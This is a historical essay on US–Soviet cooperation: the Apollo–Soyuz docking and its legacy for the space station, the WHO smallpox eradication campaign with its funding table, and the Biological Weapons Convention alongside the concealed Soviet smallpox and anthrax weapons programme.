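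In the final design, each ship had a ring with three petal-shaped guides, and either ship could play the active part in docking. The active ship extended its ring while the passive one kept its ring drawn in. The guides slid between each other and lined up the rings, which latched together. Shock absorbers on the active ship took up the remaining motion. The active ship then pulled its ring back until the two hulls met, and hooks closed to make an airtight joint.

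Only the parts of the two docking systems that touched had to match, so neither country had to copy the other's machinery. The Americans used hydraulic shock absorbers, and the Soviets used mechanical ones with electric brakes.

The two countries' spacecraft also approached their targets differently. Soyuz normally did so automatically, guided by radar and commands from the ground, while Apollo's crew did most of the work by hand. For the joint flight, Apollo would chase Soyuz. The Houston planners also wanted Apollo to launch first, because it could wait in orbit if Soyuz was late. Soyuz could stay up for only about four days, with one to spare. But the Soviets insisted on launching first, for reasons the Americans found illogical. Clarke Covington, one of the planners, said the Americans were privately convinced that the Soviets feared failure (*The Partnership*). The Soviets got their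 way and prepared a spare Soyuz.

Control centres in Houston and near Moscow each directed its own ship, and they had to agree on decisions that affected both. The crews learned each other's languages. In orbit, the Americans generally spoke Russian and the Soviets spoke English, because each man found it easier to follow his own language spoken slowly by a foreigner.

### What each side disclosed

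At first, the Americans knew so little about Soyuz that Houston's drawings of its docking system showed the spacecraft's round cabin as 2.08 metres wide instead of 2.2. Letters were slow. Gilruth wrote on 17 February 1971, and the Soviet reply of 15 March went through the American embassy, the State Department, NASA headquarters and a translator before it reached Houston at the end of the month (*The Partnership*). That summer the two sides appointed Glynn Lunney and Konstantin Bushuyev to direct the project, and the two men later kept in touch by telephone.

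The Soviets had published less about their program than NASA had, so they had more to disclose. NASA needed to know whether Soyuz was safe, since three cosmonauts had died in June 1971 when their cabin lost its air during the return to Earth. Soviet engineers explained the fault and how they had corrected it. After Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a Salyut in August 1974, the cosmonaut Vladimir Shatalov briefed the American crews and then took reporters' questions in Houston. He said the flight had tested an automatic docking system, which the Soviets wanted for unmanned supply ships.

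This openness had limits. In December 1974 the Soviets flew a full rehearsal, Soyuz 16, and NASA learned of the launch only afterward. But as the joint flight approached, the Soviets let the American crew visit the launch site at Baikonur, which foreigners seldom saw. The Americans gave the Soviets detailed information about Apollo's docking, radio and life support systems, though much about Apollo was already public.

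### The flight and its cost

Soyuz 19 took off on 15 July 1975 with Alexei Leonov and Valery Kubasov on board. Apollo followed seven and a half hours later with Thomas Stafford, Vance Brand and Donald Slayton. The ships docked two days later, about 225 kilometres up, and stayed together for nearly two days while the crews exchanged visits on live television.

The crews also carried out five joint experiments. In one, Apollo backed away and blocked the Sun so that the cosmonauts could photograph the Sun's faint outer atmosphere, as astronomers do during an eclipse. The ships then docked again with the Soviet docking gear in the active role, which confirmed that either ship's gear could take that role. During Apollo's descent, poisonous propellant fumes got into the cabin, and the three Americans needed hospital treatment but recovered.

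NASA charged $214.2 million to the project and used an Apollo spacecraft and a rocket left over from the Moon programme, together valued at $100 million. The total was about $314 million, excluding support costs that NASA may have booked elsewhere. The Soviets published no figure.

Critics called the flight a "costly space circus". They said it let the Soviet Union look like America's technical equal at American expense, and that a universal docking system was pointless because Apollo would never fly again. Its defenders valued the symbolism, the greater Soviet openness and the experience of running a joint mission. Most of the money was spent on a demonstration, as Nixon and Kissinger had wanted, and the flight's five experiments alone would not have justified the cost.

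### Why no second flight followed

NASA looked at the cost of another Apollo–Soyuz mission but never flew one. The more serious plan was to fly the Shuttle to a Salyut, a Soviet space station. According to *Soviet Space Planning*, delegations from NASA and the Soviet Academy discussed the next steps in Washington in October 1976. The two agencies had to wait until after the American presidential election to sign an agreement, and on 11 May 1977 they agreed to study a joint mission. A week later the governments renewed the space agreement for five years.

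The Shuttle and the Salyut station would have complemented each other. A Salyut could stay in orbit for up to two years. A Shuttle flight would last only about a week, but it could bring up to ten tonnes of instruments to attach to the outside of the station. NASA's *Summaries of Two U.S.-Soviet Meetings Issued* (1978) gives the results of the first working meeting, held in Moscow in November 1977. The specialists considered flying the ships separately but pointed in agreed directions, docking them for up to five days, or leaving instruments for the Salyut crew to use for about six months. They were interested in X-ray astronomy, the upper atmosphere and medicine, and planned to recommend a programme in October 1978. They assumed the first flight would take place in 1981.

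In September 1978, a month before that recommendation was due, NASA announced that the talks had ended while the government carried out a review. Relations were already strained over Soviet treatment of dissidents, and the White House was questioning whether the United States should appear as a partner in another expensive spectacle. NASA was also busy building the Shuttle, which was behind schedule.

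The talks stopped more than a year before the invasion of Afghanistan, which accounts of détente often blame for ending cooperation. The invasion ended the remaining chance of cooperation. According to *Apollo-Soyuz II (1974)* (2023), NASA then abandoned work on joint crewed flights on the State Department's advice.

Technology transfer was another concern, and in 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment expected it to remain a major one in any future space cooperation with the Soviets. The Soviets were working hard to acquire Western space technology, and American officials disagreed about which knowledge was militarily sensitive and who should decide. The Shuttle would have made this a bigger concern than Apollo, which was an old design near the end of its life. If the White House had been worried only about technology, it could have limited the plan to the option in which the ships flew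 separately. But it also had doubts about appearing beside the Soviets at all, which were harder for engineers to address.

### Monkeys, rats and comets

Biologists kept a smaller programme going. From 1975, starting with Cosmos 782, the Soviets carried American experiments on unmanned satellites that took animals and plants into orbit and brought them back. NASA flew no crews between Apollo–Soyuz and the first Shuttle flight in 1981, so these satellites gave American biologists a rare chance to study the effects of weightlessness. *Soviet Space Cooperation in Biosatellite Programs* says the Soviets had all the bargaining power, because they owned the satellite and the Americans were asking for space on it. American technology was also easier to protect here, because NASA supplied a few instruments and did not have to give the Soviets access to a spacecraft.

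The United States let the space agreement lapse in May 1982 as a sanction over Poland, but the biologists had already planned their next flight. On 14 December 1983 the Soviets launched Cosmos 1514 with two monkeys, a group of pregnant rats and four American medical devices. The five-day flight was the first on which the Soviets sent monkeys into orbit. NASA arranged the American part directly with the Soviet Academy. An internal paper in the Reagan Library describes the flight as the last joint project under the expired agreement. Another in the same folder says the benefits of that agreement had been "clearly in our favor", so the United States also lost something by letting it lapse.

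Other scientists found ways around the lapse. They kept exchanging measurements of Venus, and in early 1985 the climate group under the environmental agreement discussed joint research using satellite data. Three American instruments flew on the Soviet Vega probes to Halley's Comet, one through a West German institute and two through Hungary, though the Soviet Union did not officially recognise the American part. Cospas-Sarsat, a satellite system for finding ships and aircraft in distress, also continued because Canada and France belonged to it. It still operates and has helped to rescue tens of thousands of people.

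These arrangements maintained contacts but led to little new work. By 1984 Soviet officials were saying that even exchanges between individual scientists could not last without an agreement between the governments.

### The agreement of 1987

Reagan signed a congressional resolution in October 1984 in favour of renewing cooperation. It proposed a simulated rescue in which an astronaut wearing a jetpack would fly from the Shuttle to a Salyut. The Soviets did not take up the idea. Their officials said that the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme, was a serious obstacle and that the two governments had to settle military questions first. Soviet leaders had taken much the same position in the early 1960s, when they wanted disarmament before space cooperation.

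On 15 April 1987 US Secretary of State George Shultz and Shevardnadze signed a new five-year space agreement in Moscow. Reagan had not given up missile defence, so the Soviet government under Gorbachev had evidently relaxed its condition. The agreement listed sixteen projects, mostly data exchanges and coordination between unmanned missions, and left out joint crewed flights. In August 1991 a Soviet weather satellite carried into orbit an American instrument for mapping the ozone layer.

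### Did Apollo–Soyuz lead to the space station?

After the Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft separated in July 1975, no American spacecraft docked with a Soviet or Russian one for almost twenty years. Popular accounts still often present the flight as leading directly to the International Space Station. Conover (2022), for example, writes in *50 years ago, the United States and Soviet Union joined forces* that Apollo–Soyuz encouraged decades of collaboration that continue on the station.

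The docking gear is probably the clearest link between Apollo–Soyuz and later joint missions. Syromyatnikov's team kept improving it for Soviet use, and the Shuttle *Atlantis* used a later version, with the guides turned inward, to dock with the Russian station Mir in June 1995. Related equipment joined the first Russian and American modules of the International Space Station in 1998. The critics who called the gear useless after Apollo were therefore wrong in the long run, although it was the Soviets who had kept developing it.

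Some of the same people were involved as well. Yuri Semenov, who led the Soviet operations group in the Shuttle–Salyut talks, ran the company that built Mir's modules by the time of the Shuttle visits. Stafford, who had commanded the Apollo crew, headed an American panel that reviewed the joint programme. Both programmes had paired working groups, language training and linked control centres, but this is weaker evidence of influence, because any joint mission would need something similar. The special airlock of 1975 was no longer necessary because the Shuttle used ordinary air at sea-level pressure, as Johnson had told the Soviets in 1970 that future American ships would.

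Politics and money explain the timing. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia could barely pay for its space programme, and American officials worried that unemployed rocket engineers would sell their skills to other countries. The American station was also in trouble, and in June 1993 the House of Representatives voted to keep it by a margin of one. Later that year the two governments agreed to merge their station plans, and NASA promised Russia $400 million for work that included Shuttle flights to Mir.

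That money was linked to arms exports. In July 1993 Russia had agreed to follow international limits on missile exports and not to give India the technology to make a powerful type of rocket engine, although it could still sell India finished engines. Space cooperation helped to secure a concession on arms exports, which it had not done in 1972. But Russia badly needed the money in 1993, and the Soviet Union had never depended on NASA for funding.

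The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) credits the political rapprochement for joint programmes that had been unimaginable a few years earlier. The sequence of events supports this view: the engineers had a workable plan for a joint station visit in 1977, but it did not advance until relations changed. Apollo–Soyuz made the later work easier once both governments wanted it.

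### The station in 2026

The partnership on the International Space Station survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the head of the Russian space agency threatened to end it over Western sanctions. Each side would have trouble running the station alone. Russian engines provide much of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, and the Russian section draws part of its electricity from American solar panels.

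Since 2022 the two agencies have also exchanged seats, so that each spacecraft normally carries at least one American and one Russian. If one type of ship has to stop flying, both countries still have someone on the station to look after their equipment. Russia has committed to the station until 2028, and NASA plans to operate it until 2030 and then bring it down over a remote part of the ocean.

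In February 2026 the cosmonaut Andrei Fedyaev flew to the station on an American spacecraft built by SpaceX. Chris Williams, an American who had arrived on a Soyuz in November, was already living there. New START had expired earlier in February.

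## Smallpox eradication

The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on smallpox eradication through the World Health Organization (WHO), which coordinated the campaign from Geneva, and never signed a bilateral agreement on it. The campaign grew out of a 1958 Soviet proposal, made about eleven years before détente began.

Most of the figures below come from WHO's history of the campaign, *Smallpox and its eradication* by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988). Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, ran the campaign until 1977, and his co-authors had also worked on it or helped to certify its success. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, call the book selective and "in essence, a diplomatic exercise". They object mainly to its choice of heroes and its brief coverage of the years before 1967, and less to its tables on funding and vaccine.

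### A Soviet proposal

Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide in May 1958 at the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states. The Soviet Union had withdrawn from WHO in 1948 and had never before sent a delegation to the Assembly. The delegates were meeting in Minneapolis, so Zhdanov began with a letter from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Jenner, the English doctor who discovered vaccination.

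Zhdanov argued for eradication on practical grounds. The Soviet Union had stopped smallpox at home by 1936 with compulsory vaccination, but travellers kept bringing it back from Afghanistan and Iran, and Soviet doctors recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957. As long as the disease survived anywhere, every country had to keep paying for vaccination. He thought the world could be rid of smallpox within ten years. His government offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which kept its strength in hot countries without refrigeration.

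WHO's first director-general had suggested something similar in 1953, but the Assembly had rejected the idea as unrealistic in 1955. According to the chapter *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, delegates responded to Zhdanov's proposal by asking for a study in 1958, and they voted unanimously for eradication in 1959. The study estimated that vaccinating the 977 million people who lived in infected areas would cost about $97.7 million. WHO's regular budget for smallpox in 1960 was about $111,000.

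WHO was busy with a malaria eradication programme that had begun in 1955. The United States paid for much of it, and the Soviets had no part in it. *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), by the historian Erez Manela, describes the smallpox proposal as a Soviet attempt to take the initiative in international health. American delegates did not speak up for the proposal in 1958 or 1959, and officials in Washington thought the Soviets could show their enthusiasm by joining the malaria programme. For several years WHO had one medical officer in Geneva working on smallpox and four or five in the field. Soviet delegates complained about this at one Assembly after another.

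Bhattacharya and Campani think the usual account of these underfunded years is too bleak. WHO spent very little, but some of its member countries were doing a good deal on their own. Countries in the Americas had agreed on regional eradication in 1950, and by 1967 national campaigns in several parts of the world had reduced the number of cases, which gave the Assembly a reason to continue. Isao Arita, the Japanese doctor who succeeded Henderson, called this period the preparatory phase.

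### Washington changes its mind

By the early 1960s mosquitoes in many countries had become resistant to DDT, the malaria programme's main insecticide, and American specialists began to suggest smallpox as a better target. Manela writes that their political opportunity came in spring 1965, when the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries and President Lyndon Johnson's staff wanted ways to show support for international cooperation. WHO had chosen smallpox as the theme of World Health Day on 7 April, and an official in the American health department proposed that Johnson issue a statement. On 18 May Johnson went further and said the United States was ready to work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975".

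American officials justified health aid differently at home. One said in a speech that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty."

Marcolino Candau, WHO's director-general, doubted that eradication was possible. An expert committee had implied in 1964 that everyone would have to be vaccinated, and officials could not reach some tribes in the Amazon. Malaria eradication had already failed, and a second failure could have ruined WHO's reputation. In 1966 Candau asked for $2.4 million a year for smallpox, which the Assembly approved by a very narrow margin. Henderson later accused Candau of working against the programme behind the scenes, but Arita remembered Candau defending it.

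The intensified programme began on 1 January 1967. Smallpox then infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year in 31 countries and territories, and killed perhaps 1.5 to 2 million of them.

### Why smallpox could be eradicated

Smallpox was an unusually easy disease to find and stop. The virus infected only people, so it could not survive in animals and return later. Nobody carried it for long after recovering, and one attack normally gave lifelong immunity. People who could pass it on had a distinctive rash, which villagers recognised as readily as doctors. Ten to fourteen days passed between one round of cases and the next, so health workers had some time to act. They also had a cheap vaccine that protected people for years after a single dose.

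Other diseases lacked some of these features. Malaria spreads through mosquitoes, which are hard to eliminate. Polio paralyses no more than about one in a thousand of the people it infects, so it can spread widely before anyone notices. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and missed its target date of 2000. The chapter *Lessons and Benefits* in WHO's history warns that no other disease had such good prospects for eradication, and that even smallpox eradication came close to failing in several countries.

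### From mass vaccination to containment

WHO's handbook of July 1967 told countries to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of their people and to set up a system for finding and containing outbreaks. The 80 per cent target was based only on what officials thought a well-run campaign could achieve, and it might not be enough. If each patient would infect five others in a population with no immunity, each would still infect one person on average when 80 per cent were immune, and the disease would continue at the same level. A district of a million people would still have 200,000 who could catch it, and in a crowded city they would often meet.

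Surveillance and containment required much less vaccine. Health workers looked for cases through clinics and house searches, carrying cards with pictures of the rash. They isolated each patient they found and vaccinated the patient's household and the people nearby. They also traced the patient's contacts and the source of the infection, which often led them to another outbreak. If they did this quickly enough, the virus ran out of people to infect, even in a district where many people were unvaccinated.

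Teams in western and central Africa showed early in the campaign how well containment worked. They found that smallpox spread more slowly than most experts had believed, and 17 of the region's 21 countries were free of it within two years. Histories from the Communicable Disease Center (CDC), the American agency that ran the programme there, therefore present containment as an American discovery. However, Zhdanov's 1958 report had already recommended a similar method, which doctors in the English city of Leicester had used in the nineteenth century after residents resisted compulsory vaccination. The Assembly left that method out of its 1958 and 1959 resolutions.

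The bifurcated needle also helped. It held one drop of vaccine between its two prongs, was simple to use, and wasted less vaccine than older instruments.

Brazil had its last cases in April 1971, and Indonesia and Afghanistan in 1972. Refugees returning after the war of independence then carried smallpox back into Bangladesh, which had been free of it since 1970. From September 1973, tens of thousands of health workers searched for cases in South Asia, and they stopped the disease in Pakistan in 1974 and in India, Nepal and Bangladesh in 1975. Some of them used force. Manela recounts how the American doctor Lawrence Brilliant led a team that broke into a tribal leader's house in India at night and vaccinated him after a violent struggle. Manela considers such raids unusual, but the eradication campaign gave people little chance to refuse vaccination.

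Health workers in Ethiopia used helicopters to reach remote areas, and the country contained its last outbreak in August 1976. By then smallpox had crossed into Somalia, where the last person to catch it naturally fell ill on 26 October 1977.

Governments would stop vaccinating only if they believed the disease was gone. WHO therefore waited at least two years after a country's last known case, then sent a commission of independent scientists, including some known sceptics, to check. Indonesia told its commission it could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most other countries did the same. The 22 commissions visited 63 countries. In December 1979, the month Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, a global commission concluded that smallpox was gone. The World Health Assembly endorsed the finding in May 1980.

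### Who paid and who supplied the vaccine

The countries that had smallpox paid most of the cost of eradicating it. International spending came to about $98 million between 1967 and 1979, of which WHO's regular budget supplied $34 million. The affected countries spent about $200 million, according to an estimate from incomplete records.

The table gives the donations outside WHO's regular budget, using figures from the chapter *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. It leaves out $2.4 million from other United Nations bodies.

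| Donor, 1967–1979 ($ million) | Cash to WHO's smallpox fund | Goods to the fund | Direct aid to countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.3 | 1.3 | 17.4 | 25.0 |
| Sweden | 15.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 15.7 |
| Soviet Union | 0 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| Netherlands | 2.6 | 0.2 | under 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Canada | 1.3 | 1.2 | under 0.1 | 2.5 |
| All other donors | 6.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 9.8 |
| Total | 31.9 | 8.4 | 24.3 | 64.6 |

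The United States and the Soviet Union gave just over half of these donations. Their share covered only about a ninth of the campaign's estimated cost of $298 million, but both countries also paid into WHO's regular budget, and the United States was its largest contributor. Manela treats the American $25 million as payments to the programme's account, but more than two-thirds of it went directly to individual countries. Sweden gave more cash to WHO's fund than the United States and the Soviet Union combined.

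Dollar figures understate the Soviet contribution. The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine directly to other countries between 1958 and 1979, and about 300 million more through WHO's fund. The United States gave about 190 million directly, mostly in western and central Africa. Donors valued their own vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, but producing a thousand doses in an industrialised country cost $30 to $40. At that cost, the 1.7 billion Soviet doses would have been worth $51 million to $68 million. The comparison with the American $25 million is rough because some of the Soviet doses date from before 1967, when the table begins, but it is hard to argue that the Soviets gave less.

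The Soviet share of the vaccine is also easy to exaggerate. Manela writes that the Soviets supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses used in the campaign, but two billion is about what all donors gave together. Laboratories in the affected regions also made vaccine. By 1971 they were producing some 250 million doses a year, enough to match the donated total in eight years. India relied heavily on Soviet vaccine at first and then increasingly made its own.

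American staff are harder to count. According to *Smallpox Eradication*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington research institute) with the Brookings Institution, the United States provided more than 100 technical staff, and people from 73 countries served in the international programme. WHO never had more than 150 professionals, including consultants, working on smallpox in any one year. National programmes at times employed as many as 150,000 people.

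### How officials handled disputes

WHO's leaders had asked Washington to send Henderson, partly because they wanted the Americans to take responsibility if eradication failed. The Soviets objected because they had proposed the campaign and thought a Soviet doctor should lead it. At the next Assembly, Henderson nervously asked Dmitri Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation and later co-chairman of the American–Soviet health committee, to keep sending vaccine. Venediktov replied that the Soviets had "checked you out", had decided Henderson was an honest scientist, and would support him fully. Venediktov could officially promise vaccine for only a year at a time, but he explained that in a planned economy a factory with a quota usually kept meeting it.

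This story comes from Henderson, and Manela suspects that he made relations with the Soviets sound smoother than they were. Other evidence shows that he worked on the relationship. He always credited the Soviets with starting the campaign, and when they wanted more of their own people on the staff, he went to Moscow to help choose candidates.

Soviet vaccine quality was a more serious problem, because people given weak vaccine are unprotected without knowing it. Some batches were ineffective. Henderson raised the matter privately with Soviet officials and worked with them on quality controls. In a confidential memorandum of October 1968, he told colleagues that such problems should "not be openly discussed" and that time and persistence would settle them. The Standing Consultative Commission later kept its arguments about missile silos private for much the same reason.

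Henderson could also cite an existing rule. When WHO accepted the first Soviet gift in 1958, Milton Siegel, an American official there, added a condition that all donated vaccine must be of acceptable quality. From 1967 Henderson's staff applied it to every country's vaccine, including doses that donors sent directly to governments. Two reference laboratories tested the vaccine. Much of what developing countries produced, and some from other industrialised countries, also failed at first. Soviet officials could therefore fix their vaccine without admitting that it was worse than everyone else's.

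Henderson remembered losing only one political quarrel, over a phrase about the "final inch" that staff hunting for the last cases had adopted from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Ivan Ladnyi, the Soviet co-author, insisted on leaving it out of their report.

### Did the superpowers work together?

For the first few years of the smallpox programme, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly worked in different places, though popular accounts often say they eradicated the disease together. They had a common goal, but American teams in countries such as Nigeria had little to do with Soviet vaccine factories. The United States supplied almost everything for the programme in western and central Africa, including the vaccine. WHO paid for petrol and vehicle repairs there because American rules did not allow Washington to. The Soviet Union sent vaccine to India, Afghanistan,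 Burma and other countries under its own agreements with them. Direct aid of this kind made up more than half of international spending on smallpox between 1967 and 1970.

The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together inside WHO. Henderson's unit in Geneva had only ten people, and from 1967 one of its medical officers was usually Soviet. The unit sent samples from suspected patients to Atlanta one week and Moscow the next, so that neither laboratory had too many to test. It relied on both laboratories' results, and a mistake by either could have sent a team to the wrong place or left an outbreak uncontained. American and Soviet vaccine specialists helped write a common production manual with colleagues from Canada, Britain and the Netherlands. Henderson briefed both countries' delegations before each Assembly and relied on their diplomats to press uncooperative health officials.

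In India, American and Soviet epidemiologists both worked for WHO, and vaccinators used Soviet and Indian vaccine. Sweden provided much of the money after 1973. But Bhattacharya and Campani stress that the Indian authorities kept firm control of operations, and the foreigners could not simply tell them what to do.

The United States and the Soviet Union depended on each other in the sense that the campaign would have been much slower if either had not taken part. Most of the time, though, they worked separately and depended on WHO to combine their efforts. The technical agreements required American and Soviet officials to agree on a joint budget or a list of projects, but the smallpox campaign did not.

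### Explanations for its success

CSIS and Brookings studied smallpox eradication for a project on how the United States and China could cooperate. They give three reasons the US-Soviet effort succeeded: WHO brought the two countries together, eradication served each country's interests, and health experts could work largely free of politics.

Both countries had a self-interest in eradicating smallpox. Protecting the United States from the disease cost about $150 million in 1968, including working time lost to vaccination and its side effects. All the American donations to the campaign equalled about two months of that cost. But the United States had much the same interest in 1958, when it did nothing for Zhdanov's proposal, so self-interest does not explain why Washington waited seven years.

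Rivalry better explains the timing. The Soviets wanted an alternative to the American malaria programme, and Johnson wanted to repair his country's image during the Vietnam War. The historian Bob Reinhardt gives most weight to the American side. According to Bhattacharya and Campani, he treats the intensified programme as an extension of America's Cold War battlefields and says little about what other countries did before it. Rivalry also held the campaign back, since Washington at first ignored smallpox partly because the idea was Soviet. Smallpox eradication became useful to the Americans only when malaria eradication was failing and they needed another project.

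Manela argues that WHO was valuable partly because both superpowers could accept it taking credit for the success, which neither wanted to concede to the other. WHO could also send staff into countries that would have distrusted American or Soviet ones, and its certification was more convincing than either government's word would have been. But WHO also had drawbacks as the host. China and East Germany were not yet members when the intensified programme began, regional directors often refused to move money to where Henderson needed it, and Candau had never been keen on the campaign.

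Manela also finds that once political leaders had approved the campaign, they paid it little attention. That left people such as Henderson and Venediktov free to settle problems themselves. They agreed that science could make poor countries healthier, whatever they thought of each other's political systems. The CDC's director could send staff to Bangladesh without many questions from his superiors. But the leaders also provided little money. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox was in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that he had no funds for the work there beyond April or May.

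The CSIS–Brookings study looks closely at only one success, so it is difficult to say how much each of these reasons mattered. The malaria programme also had American support, dedicated experts and WHO as its host, but it failed. The biology of smallpox and the work of the affected countries were at least as important as relations between the superpowers.

### The campaign and détente

Détente cannot have caused the campaign. Zhdanov made his proposal in 1958, and Soviet delegates kept pressing for it through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Johnson offered American support in the same spring that he sent combat troops to Vietnam. The intensified programme had been running for two years when Nixon took office. CSIS describes the campaign as a practical application of détente, but only because it dates détente from Nikita Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence in the 1950s.

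Better relations might still have helped in the later years, but there is little evidence of this in the funding. Direct aid to countries, nearly all of it American or Soviet, peaked at $4.3 million in 1969 and had fallen to $1.4 million by 1972, the year of the Moscow summit, because the African programme had finished its main work and India needed less Soviet vaccine. The United States later gave several million dollars for Ethiopia. The biggest new donor after 1973 was Sweden, which had no part in détente between the superpowers and gave because WHO asked for help in India and Bangladesh.

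The campaign shows that American and Soviet health officials could cooperate for years without a summit or a treaty between their governments. It is weaker evidence that they could have continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, because smallpox was already gone by then. It also doesn't show that the two governments trusted each other, since the Soviet military was secretly making the virus into a weapon while Soviet doctors helped eradicate the disease.

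## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet smallpox weapon

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, six weeks before the Moscow summit. It had been donating smallpox vaccine since 1958, and for part of that time its military scientists had been developing smallpox as a weapon. Soviet leaders enlarged the weapons programme at about the time they signed the ban, and hid the programme from the doctors working with Soviet colleagues to eradicate smallpox.

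### A ban without inspections

Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, ordered the destruction of American stockpiles and limited further research to defence. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* links his decision to growing pressure at home and abroad over the American use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The Geneva Protocol already banned the use of biological weapons in war, but it let governments develop and store them.

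Britain had proposed a treaty to close that gap. Its draft banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators left out both provisions, according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. They presented identical drafts in Geneva in August 1971, and the convention came into force on 26 March 1975.

Article I bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether a laboratory can legally grow a dangerous virus may therefore depend on what its managers intend. National technical means were little help, because analysts cannot tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant in a satellite photograph. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

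The United States accepted these terms partly because it had already decided to give up the weapons whatever other countries did. Davis (1999), a former British intelligence officer, argues in *Nuclear blindness* that the American renunciation and the convention caused Western governments "to go to sleep". They closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let experts retire or move to other work. Davis had helped uncover the Soviet programme and wanted governments to take the threat more seriously, but the American record supports him. In *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, Tucker and Zilinskas (2002) reviewed American intelligence assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s and found no firm evidence in them of a Soviet offensive programme, which by then was decades old.

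### The expansion

The Soviet programme probably began with a secret decree in 1928. It expanded to smallpox in the 1960s, when the defence ministry told scientists who had been improving smallpox vaccination to work on the virus as a weapon as well.

CISSM dates the approval of a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program to the end of 1971, while Tucker and Zilinskas put it shortly after the Soviet government agreed to sign the convention. Either way, Soviet leaders were already planning to break the convention before it took effect. The work became illegal only in 1975, when the Soviet Union ratified the convention.

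Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Zilinskas, told Congress that 40 to 50 facilities took part, under Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health (US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). By the late 1980s about 60,000 people worked in the programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest of its kind.

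The reasons for the expansion are harder to establish. An American intelligence disinformation effort could have led Moscow to believe the United States was still working on these weapons. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists and concluded that the effort had not affected the decision. CISSM gives a small group of scientists much of the credit for keeping the programme alive. They had an interest in doing so because military money could pay for biology research that the Soviet Union might otherwise have neglected.

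### The Aralsk outbreak

In August 1971, while diplomats in Geneva were discussing the new drafts, a fisheries researcher came home with a fever to Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, and then developed a rash. Her nine-year-old brother fell ill later that month. Doctors did not recognise the disease as smallpox until September. By early October, ten people had caught it and three had died, two of them babies. Health workers vaccinated almost 50,000 people in under two weeks and nearly sealed off the city. The Soviet government did not tell WHO, although international rules required it to.

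Foreign specialists learned the details only after Bakyt Atshabar, who ran a Kazakh disease institute, gave the original Soviet medical report to an American research centre. Tucker and Zilinskas published the report in 2002 with an analysis by Alan Zelicoff, a doctor at an American weapons laboratory. Zelicoff argued that the researcher had caught smallpox from a weapons test. Her ship, the *Lev Berg*, had sailed near Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons.

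Soviet investigators had written that she probably caught the disease in a port. When Zelicoff telephoned her in 2002, she said that she had never gone ashore and that women on the ship were not allowed to. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, told a Moscow newspaper in 2001 that a test on the island caused the outbreak. The Los Angeles Times (2002) quotes him as saying he telephoned Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, about it.

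Tucker and Zilinskas collected commentaries from specialists, who did not all agree. Donald Henderson, who had led WHO's eradication campaign, thought Zelicoff's wider analysis was flawed but accepted the outbreak as further evidence that the Soviets were developing a smallpox weapon. Peter Jahrling, an American army scientist, found the circumstantial case compelling. Serguei Popov, who had worked in Biopreparat's laboratories for more than 16 years, said a smallpox weapon had been tested on the island in the early 1970s.

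Jack Woodall, an epidemiologist in Brazil, thought the evidence was too weak to show whether the infection came from a port or a weapons test. Smallpox was still present in Afghanistan and had reached north-eastern Iran in October 1970, so a traveller could have brought it to the Aral Sea. Soviet officials often hid epidemics that had nothing to do with weapons, which makes their silence less suspicious. Burgasov was a poor witness because he had spread a false story about a different outbreak and wrongly remembered that everyone infected at Aralsk had died. The Soviet report also contradicts the researcher's account in several places. It says that she had bought cloth in one port and that a friend on board had fallen ill the day before she did.

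Woodall suggested looking for the ship's log and comparing any surviving virus with the strain then circulating in Afghanistan. Without such evidence, a weapons test remains unproven, but the ship's route and the known use of the island make it the more likely explanation. There is no doubt that the outbreak happened and that the government concealed it from WHO.

### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, shortly before Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Tucker and Zilinskas put the number at 85 or more. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 American officials said spores had escaped from a military laboratory. Some allied governments and independent American experts thought the evidence was insufficient.

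Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the ban on biological weapons, was among the sceptics. In 1988 Burgasov came to the United States with autopsy records and photographs. He finally persuaded many Western scientists of the meat story, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* included a contribution by Meselson beside an appeal that criticised the American government for refusing to face evidence that it was wrong. But the appeal also asked both countries to open their biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists, which would have been a good way to check whether the American government was wrong.

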